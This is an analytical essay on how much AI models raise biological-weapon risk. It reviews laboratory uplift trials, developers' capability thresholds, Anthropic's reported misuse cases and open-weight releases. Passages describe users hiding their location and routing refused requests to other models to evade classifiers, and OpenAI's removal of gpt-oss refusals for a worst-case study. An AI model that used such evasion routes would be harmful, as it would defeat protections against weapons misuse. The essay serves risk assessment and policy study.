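The results of the two studies differ partly because the tasks were different. A person answering a question on a computer can copy a correct answer from a model without understanding it, but in a laboratory the same person has to carry it out by hand. The computer study measured average accuracy over many questions, which picks up small improvements, while the laboratory trial's main outcome counted only people who succeeded at three difficult tasks. Some participants in the computer study also had experience testing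 language models or writing prompts for them.

Participants in both studies struggled to use models well. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than the people using them, so some participants must have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

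Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from models that had safeguards. This evidence is limited because participants were reporting their own impressions, and novices may not have been able to tell when a model was withholding something. They were also working on test questions, which many safeguards are meant to allow. The figure suggests that in mid-2025 safeguards let through most of what a beginner would need for problems of this kind, but it doesn't show that they would fail against an openly malicious request.

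### Is tacit knowledge the barrier?

Many people took the laboratory result as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and that carrying them out is the hard part. On this view, biologists learn as surgeons and plumbers do, by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. Students need many attempts just to learn to move a small amount of liquid accurately. A chatbot that makes instructions easier to find would therefore remove only a small obstacle.

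That does not fully explain the trial's results, because models helped more with a manual task than with one that depends on information. The clearest gain was in cell culture, which requires people to keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. There was no gain in assembling DNA, where participants first had to solve a problem on paper.

Transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models help explain why. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the transcripts and the participants' laboratory notebooks to trace the consequences for the DNA task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND.

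The first part of the task was to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them. This required no laboratory work, so a good model should have been able to do it. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. In the original analysis, the researchers counted 56 of those requests as correct, so almost everyone who made a request seemed to have completed this part. Only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

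But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% in the original analysis.

| Stage of the DNA task, people with models | Number |
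|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, 31 therefore failed at the planning stage, and 17 of the remaining 29 failed in the laboratory. A lack of tacit knowledge may explain many of the laboratory failures, but it can't explain the planning failures.

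Better advice might have helped many more people complete the DNA task without producing a significant difference in how many completed all the core tasks. If a perfect model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. Four of the 12 completed all the core tasks, so at the same rate about eight of the 25 would have done so. That would be 11% of the group, well above the 6.6% without models but still short of the 13 people needed for a significant difference. This estimate is probably too high, because people who could recognise bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But a perfect model might also have helped some of the 17 people who never requested materials.

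Rodriguez and colleagues' counts cover only the group with models, so they don't show whether people who relied on the internet made the same mistakes as often. Models also don't cause every wrong choice recorded in a notebook. The two groups succeeded at the DNA task at about the same rate, so the models' bad advice may have done little harm compared with having no model. The missed opportunity was larger, because a correct answer at this stage would have saved many people weeks of work that could not have succeeded.

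Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure in the right order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

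Jia and colleagues rely partly on indirect evidence, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms. Most of those people had teachers and colleagues, whereas a lone attacker might have neither. The trial is a better test because the participants received only safety training. About four in five learned to measure small volumes accurately, and more than half of the internet group kept cells healthy, although the researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for people without a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Few participants succeeded at producing a virus or measuring RNA, which suggests that eight weeks is not enough for most people to go much further.

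Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, notes that a project of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance overall, and concludes that help with some of the steps would leave the odds extremely low. The calculation is correct if success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, but in the trial they were strongly related. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus, so if skill at the DNA task had been unrelated to the rest, about 18% × 12% = 2.2% of the internet group would have completed the core tasks. The actual share was three times as high, and in the group with models it was nearly twice what the same calculation predicts.

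People who pass one stage are more likely than average to pass the next, but Olvera's broader point still holds because a real project has many stages that the trial left out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some procedures, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The 6% success rate is therefore probably well above what the same people would achieve alone in 156 hours. But a determined attacker could take much longer, and the trial can't show how many participants would have succeeded after six months or a year.

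### Newer models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The participants' models were nearly all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, though OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Any claim about how much current models help a novice in a laboratory is therefore an inference from other kinds of evidence.

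Some of that evidence suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The second improvement may matter more, because novices often don't know what to ask. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many biology test questions are now so easy that they don't distinguish between models, and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult questions thought to matter for real-world risk.

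AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, could also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests such agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. In the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. A version of o4-mini was available in Active Site's trial, where most people failed at a task of the same general kind. Models may therefore become useful in the laboratory sooner by directing robots than by advising beginners, but only to people who have access to a robot.

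Models are still weak at the kind of expert judgement that Jia and colleagues think takes years to learn. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided and may not have captured every sensible choice. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it, though a novice is unlikely to know which hint to give.

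Even a perfect measurement of today's models would not cover most of the steps in an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the risk from beginning to end is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of separate parts. The Active Site trial is one of these. Its result for the internet group will stay useful longest, because it doesn't depend on any model. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed without AI, and future researchers can now compare their results with a measured rate of 6.6%.

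METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published lessons from the trial written by one of its authors, who proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the costs are fixed and adding another model would be cheap. The author warns that trials may underestimate what people can do with AI in the real world, where users have more time to learn and other companies build better tools around the models.

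A repeat of the trial would need to be larger, or at least easier for participants to complete. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025. With groups of the original size, they would probably fail to detect even an increase to 11%, the median forecast for 2030 among Parry and colleagues' forecasters. Another result of "no significant difference" would then be likely whether or not models had become noticeably more useful. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving people more time, or by registering progress through the smaller steps, where the first trial found its most consistent differences, as the main outcome.

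## Help for trained scientists

About three quarters of the risk in Righetti's baseline comes from roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in wet-lab biology, and Active Site's trial can't show what AI does for them. They already know basic technique, but a model might still help them with a method outside their speciality, find a flaw in an experimental plan, or answer questions they have no colleague to ask.

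Few people have both the skill and the wish to cause an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on two ways AI could increase the danger. It could give malicious people the skill they lack, and it could let people who already have expertise do more damage. Most experiments and forecasts so far concern the first.

### Fewer people, with less room to improve

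Righetti gives people with doctorates a 20% chance of making a virus in a laboratory, so AI can raise their success rate fivefold at most. Science graduates start at 1%, which leaves room for a hundredfold increase. AI's effect on people with doctorates is also limited by how rarely they try, which at Righetti's rate of intent is about once every 22 years for the whole group. If every such attempt led to the release of a virus, and each release had the 20% chance of causing an epidemic that his model assumes, the annual probability of an epidemic would be about 0.94%, with nothing changed for anyone else.

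Trained people might also use AI to choose or make a more dangerous pathogen, which few beginners could do. The next table changes only Righetti's central values for people with doctorates. The fourfold increase in deaths comes from his scenario of more dangerous viruses. The doublings of the chance of an epidemic are illustrative.

| Change for people with doctorates | Annual probability of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
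|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 4,100 |
| Laboratory success doubles to 40% | 0.28% | 7,100 |
| Laboratory success rises to 100% | 0.64% | 16,000 |
| Laboratory success doubles, and so does the chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 0.52% | 13,000 |
| The same, with four times as many deaths per epidemic | 0.52% | 49,000 |

In the last row, the probability is about three times the baseline, but expected deaths are 12 times as high. A survey limited to whether an epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people would miss most of that difference.

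### What tests with experts have found

Almost all the evidence on experts comes from written tasks. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on planning tasks, giving some participants GPT-4 and others only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that people who know more can use a model better.

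Anthropic found a larger effect in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, those with access to AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. If laboratory success among people with doctorates rose by the same factor of 1.7, Righetti's estimate of the annual probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.25%.

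The results for novices show that doing well on paper doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory. Trained scientists should have less trouble, because they already have the manual skills and can recognise some bad advice. But nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with trained scientists, so the size of their advantage over novices is a guess.

Anthropic also ran a tabletop exercise in which teams of generalist biologists using the later Claude Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. If a model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, Righetti's 20% is probably too low for people with access to such a model.

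Company claims about faster research are harder to use. Anthropic says its protein design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If those parts had taken a fifth of a project's time, the project would be only 18% shorter, because the rest would take as long as before. The rest would often include growing and testing biological material.

### Thresholds for dangerous capability

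AI developers publish thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for models that can help people with little training and another for models that can help with new kinds of weapon.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using known chemical or biological weapons |
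| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without the rarest specialists | Developing and using novel weapons |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Developing a highly dangerous new threat |

(OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.)

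CB-1 and High mostly concern people like those in Active Site's trial, who had a science education but little laboratory experience. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. A model can therefore reach CB-1 without being much use to a professional virologist.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model did not reach CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 for general use, with more safeguards. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July, and in September it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also fell short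 of CB-2.

The wording of CB-2 had changed shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification rather than a substantive change. But a model that greatly speeds up a competent team, while leaving it dependent on one rare specialist, could plausibly meet the old description and not the new one. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers comes close to describing such a model.

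OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with its ChatGPT agent. It said it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, although that model scored 43.8% on a test about laboratory protocols on which experts score 54%. The classification is a precaution about a model's overall ability, so a model can receive it without beating experts on every test.

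### The tests and who checks them

Developers test their models with written questions, automated tasks and exercises with people. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test as substantially more informative than the multiple-choice tests that developers also use. According to the Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on it without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. That result is relevant to CB-1, and perhaps to troubleshooting by experts, but answering questions about known difficulties isn't the same as designing a new pathogen.

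For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on exercises with people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, raises this reliance as its first concern. Such exercises need scarce experts, take a long time and are hard for others to repeat. The review also found that Anthropic added its latest automated test for CB-2, an RNA sequence design task, in May 2026, before releasing either Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1.

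Older tests also stop being useful as models improve, because a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, reports that the model reached the top of many of these tests, and that Anthropic had to use judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low.

Outside checks are limited. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release, but the agreement Anthropic reports was about automated AI research, not biology. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 worked from what Anthropic had published. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes this as a general problem, because developers often rely on private tests and define their thresholds in different terms, so third parties can't easily confirm whether a model has crossed one.

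### Why a threshold is not a probability

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the probability of a pandemic also depends on how many people try to cause one, whether they can use the model, and what happens after a pathogen is released. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), are the same model with different safeguards. An attacker would get much less from the restricted version if its safeguards worked, even though the underlying capability is the same.

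A developer that treats a model as dangerous because it can't rule out a capability might think there is a 30% chance that the model has it, or a 90% chance, and the public announcement would be the same. Suppose that Righetti's AI scenario, with an annual probability of 1.14%, describes a world where people have a CB-1 model without safeguards, and that his 0.16% describes a world where they don't. The weighted average is then 0.45% a year if the developer's estimate is 30%, and 1.04% if it is 90%.

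*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried to convert such thresholds into expected harm. Its method multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting harm, then adjusts the product for how people get the model. A public service has an exposure of 1, a restricted one less than 1, and published weights possibly more than 1. The method produced rough numbers for cyberattacks, where there are many incidents to count, but the evidence for biology was too thin to support a defensible number.

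### Five cases from Anthropic's users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and they reached the models through intermediaries or accounts that hid their location. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins, which don't spread from person to person. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

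The first case began with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier, a program that blocks dangerous requests, stopped the exchanges about the application. An investigation then led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research, while the platform sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse.

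In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifier limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models helped mainly with clerical work, data analysis and study design, and that the benefit was limited. The data suggested that the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus.

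A customer of another intermediary used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experiments and statistics. The proposed research was on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. Anthropic's classifier allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

In the two toxin cases, researchers on state-supported programmes used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One researcher told Claude to keep the identity of some toxins vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this through because Anthropic built it mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

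Two of the five cases involve chemicals that can't cause a pandemic, and one of the other three produced little benefit, by Anthropic's account. The five are also a selection of the most notable cases. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rate of weapons work can't be calculated from that figure, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the efforts had serious dual-use potential and can't count users who evaded detection.

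### Weapons work or ordinary research

Experts drew very different conclusions from the same descriptions. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, saw state-sponsored weapons work and spoke of "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many or all of the experiments were basic biology. He reasoned that researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature to learn how a virus behaves, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account of the dispute. Andersen also worried that companies could now decide which research goes ahead.

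Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments on viruses, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that nobody could tell from the report how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. To judge that, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and separate evidence that the country had such a programme.

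Wain-Hobson attributes a more worried quotation to Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary biologist at MIT. According to the quotation, the cases are not evidence of an imminent attack, but faster biology is alarming in a country with fragile medical supply chains and falling trust in public health. The words may not be Esvelt's, because one phrase closely matches a section heading in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, "I am very, very worried".

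Wain-Hobson complains that nobody in the *Science* article mentioned that the users had hidden their identities, which he wouldn't expect conscientious researchers to do. But scientists in these countries have to hide their location to use Claude at all, whatever they study. If weapons researchers and ordinary researchers are equally likely to do so, concealment doesn't help tell them apart. The request to keep toxins vague in internal reports is more suspicious, although commercial secrecy or ordinary government classification could also explain it.

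Secrecy inside a programme can mislead its own scientists, so a scientist's sincere account of a project might be wrong. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research. But there is far more ordinary virology than weapons work, so harmless-looking research is probably not part of a weapons programme.

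Koblentz's position seems the most reasonable. The descriptions show that scientists in state-linked institutions want American AI models and will go to some trouble to get them. They don't show what the work was for, and outsiders can't investigate further while the names remain secret. Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion that developers should check who their users are and keep enough data to detect misuse, because it already sells its models under such conditions.

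The cases are better evidence of demand than of uplift. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, saw nothing in them that scientists couldn't have done without AI. But he thought that AI made the methods accessible to more people and that the risk of finding new ways to make viruses more harmful was very real.

### Working viruses designed with AI

A team at Stanford University has used AI to design complete, working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The result appeared in *Science* in August 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes it as the first time anyone had used generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature.

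The Stanford team used a specialised biological model. Such models can have much the same structure as a chatbot, but they learn from genetic sequences instead of text and produce sequences instead of sentences. Wain-Hobson's *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* reports that the team trained its model on 14,266 genomes from one group of bacterial viruses and built 285 of the resulting designs. Sixteen of them (5.6%) worked.

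Wain-Hobson asks whether that should count as a success, given the 269 failures. For most practical purposes it should, because at a success rate of 5.6%, a laboratory that built 52 designs would have a 95% chance of getting at least one working virus.

His other objection is more serious. The model had thousands of related genomes to learn from, but there are very few examples of animal viruses that came to spread efficiently among people. The bacterial experiment was also easy to check, because researchers can see in a dish whether a virus kills bacteria. No comparable laboratory test shows whether a virus would spread through a human population. An attacker could produce many candidates and still not know which, if any, would start an epidemic.

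Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that specialised tools already beat experts at some design tasks, so moderately skilled people can change properties of existing viruses. He doesn't think the tools can invent a new virus from nothing, and people would still need laboratory supplies to make one.

His clearest evidence comes from designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022, about one design in a thousand worked, and by 2025 about half did. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would have needed about 3,000 designs in 2022 and five in 2025. A small team can therefore do some projects that previously needed a large one. But attaching to a target is a much simpler property than spreading between people, which depends on many parts of a virus and on the people it infects.

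A general model can explain a method, write software and interpret results, while a specialised model proposes the biological design. The combination could matter most for scientists who know biology but not programming. In one of Anthropic's toxin cases, the researcher used Claude to build a system that generated new designs, an early example of a chatbot helping someone create a specialised tool.

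Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports a related warning that more than 100 researchers endorsed in *Science* in February. They said that consumer chatbots couldn't design pathogens, but that future models trained on sensitive virus data could make misuse easier. They proposed restricting a narrow set of new data, such as data linking a virus's genes to how well it spreads, and leaving most biological data open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the paper's authors, noted that some developers already leave virus data out of training. Others could add the data later if it remained public.

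### How far an estimate should move

Any adjustment should depend on how much of the existing risk is limited by scientists' ability. Let c be the share of the risk that rises in proportion to their success, and m the factor by which AI raises that success. Then

new risk = old risk × (1 + c(m − 1)).

In Righetti's model, c, the share of the baseline risk that comes from people with doctorates, is about 74%. If their chance of success doubles, the total risk rises by 74%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. For the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 0.3%, c should be lower because that figure also covers states, large groups and accidents. The same doubling would raise 0.3% to about 0.38% if c is 25%, and to 0.45% if c is 50%.

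It is hard to defend a value of m much above two on current evidence. Anthropic's trial gives about 1.7 for written plans, and an expert can't overcome every practical obstacle with a better plan. An increase of about 0.08 or 0.15 percentage points is also small compared with the disagreement in Parry and colleagues' panel, whose upper and lower quartiles differed by a factor of 200. Anyone who has already raised their forecast because models match top virologists on a written test should add even less, since part of that increase probably already accounted for help to experts.

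States are the main reason to keep c low. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme without AI, so a government with money and scientists is probably held back mainly by reluctance to use a contagious weapon. The disease could spread to its own population or allies, and other states might retaliate if they traced the attack. AI changes none of this directly. It could matter more for a poorer state with few specialists, or for one that hopes a new pathogen would be harder to trace.

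In the XPT, superforecasters expected 0.15 state attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050, or about 0.5% a year. If ability were the limiting factor in a fifth of that risk, and AI doubled the success rate of the programmes involved, the figure would rise to about 0.6%. The fifth is only an assumption. Evidence that more states had started biological weapons programmes would matter more than another improvement in AI models. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, points out that the United States now accuses North Korea and Russia of having such programmes and suspects China and Iran. These allegations concern governments' intentions, and would be worrying even if their scientists had no access to AI.

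Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The 70% figure doesn't measure how large an increase they expect. An expert could agree whether they thought the annual risk had risen from 0.3% to 0.4% or from 0.3% to 3%.

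Accidents may justify a separate adjustment, because reluctance to use a weapon doesn't prevent them. Anthropic notes that research like that in its second case can lead to serious laboratory accidents. If AI led laboratories to do a third more of these experiments with the same standard of care, the risk of an accident from them would rise by about a third. If half of the Institute's 0.3% came from such accidents, that would add 0.05 percentage points. AI could also reduce the number of dangerous experiments, if scientists trusted computer predictions enough to skip some.

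## Releasing model weights openly

The scientists in Anthropic's five cases were using its servers, so the company could examine their conversations, block some requests and close accounts. If the scientists had downloaded an open-weight model and run it themselves, no AI company could have done any of this.

Removing an open model's safeguards is quick and cheap, according to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can't withdraw the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude that current AI rules are not equipped to deal with these risks, but they also want to move beyond a simple choice between open and closed models.

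The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could in principle watch for misuse. The need for expensive hardware is temporary. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of today's best models within a year or less.

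In Righetti's AI scenario, every potential attacker gets full help from AI models, without refusals. That is closer to a world with a highly capable open-weight model than to one where companies sell supervised access.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss language models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger one. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which is little help in predicting how an altered copy would behave.

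*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars could do with gpt-oss. The researchers altered the model so that it almost never refused and was as good at biology as they could make it. They then gave it four of OpenAI's own biology tests and four from SecureBio, and compared its results with those of OpenAI's o3 and open models from Chinese developers.

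| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

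The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The altered version scored higher than experts, who got 20%. It still scored below the experts' 54% at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had specifically tried to improve this skill.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, but would not significantly advance that capability. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

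The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because o3 matched a top team of virologists in April 2025, a result that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had associated with a risk of 1.5% a year. OpenAI had nevertheless judged o3 to be below its High threshold, which made a model no better than o3 seem acceptable. The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so less than four months after OpenAI released o3, anyone able to alter gpt-oss could get similar help with biology without any supervision.

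Most lone actors would lack the imagined attacker's budget and couldn't do the technical work. They might not need to, because one capable group can alter a model and publish the result. People have already published versions of many open models with refusals removed, although this is much easier than making a model better at biology.

The study's comparisons could overstate or understate how much gpt-oss added. The researchers altered gpt-oss but not the other open models, so they probably overestimated how much it added to them. But they also used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from the public service by evading its safeguards. Evading safeguards takes effort, and attackers can lose their accounts, so o3 was less useful to them than the comparison assumes, and gpt-oss added more.

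Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full potential. Their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although its conclusion is easier to check than most developers' claims because SecureBio was involved and the results are public.

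### The lag behind closed models

The best open models today are much more capable than gpt-oss. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the leading open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading closed ones between January and May 2026. The gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

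Other estimates are mostly longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another leading Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

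| Measured by | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

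Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train their models on public tests, or on questions like them, which may inflate open models' scores. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compared public tests with private ones and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. By that reasoning, Epoch AI's four-month gap could be nearly eight months. The analysis also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, whose versions of open models may perform worse than the originals. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple set-ups rather than in the software people use for real work.

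None of these lags is for biology. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined another leading open-weight model but focused on cyberattacks. As of early November 2026, neither institute appears to have published a test this year of how much an open model can do in biology.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and found that the model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count as much as a correct one. In Active Site's trial, participants lost weeks of work because of wrong answers from AI models.

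SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a similar pattern. Its test contains questions that biosecurity experts think a model should refuse, along with harmless ones that it should answer. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. This difference matters mainly for people who use a model without modifying it, since others can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

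Evidence about what open models can do in biology is therefore indirect. A version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, open or closed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. If the lag in biology is also four months, an open model would have matched that score by late August. If the lag is eight months, one will match it in late December.

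GLM-5.2 is also about as capable overall as a model OpenAI released five months after the company first treated a model as High in biology. If general ability is a good guide to biological ability, the public has had an open model of roughly that class since June 2026. Wallace and colleagues had predicted that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

### The case for judging each release by what it adds

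People who favour open release often argue that it should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what attackers can already get. Publishing a model that explains virology well barely changes the danger if an equally good one is already free to download. Attackers also have textbooks, research papers and whatever they can get out of closed models.

Any decision to release weights also has to account for the benefits. AISI calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and notes that they make the market less concentrated and let many people look for flaws. They also help safety research. For example, outside researchers can retrain an open model to test whether its safeguards survive, which they usually can't do with a closed one.

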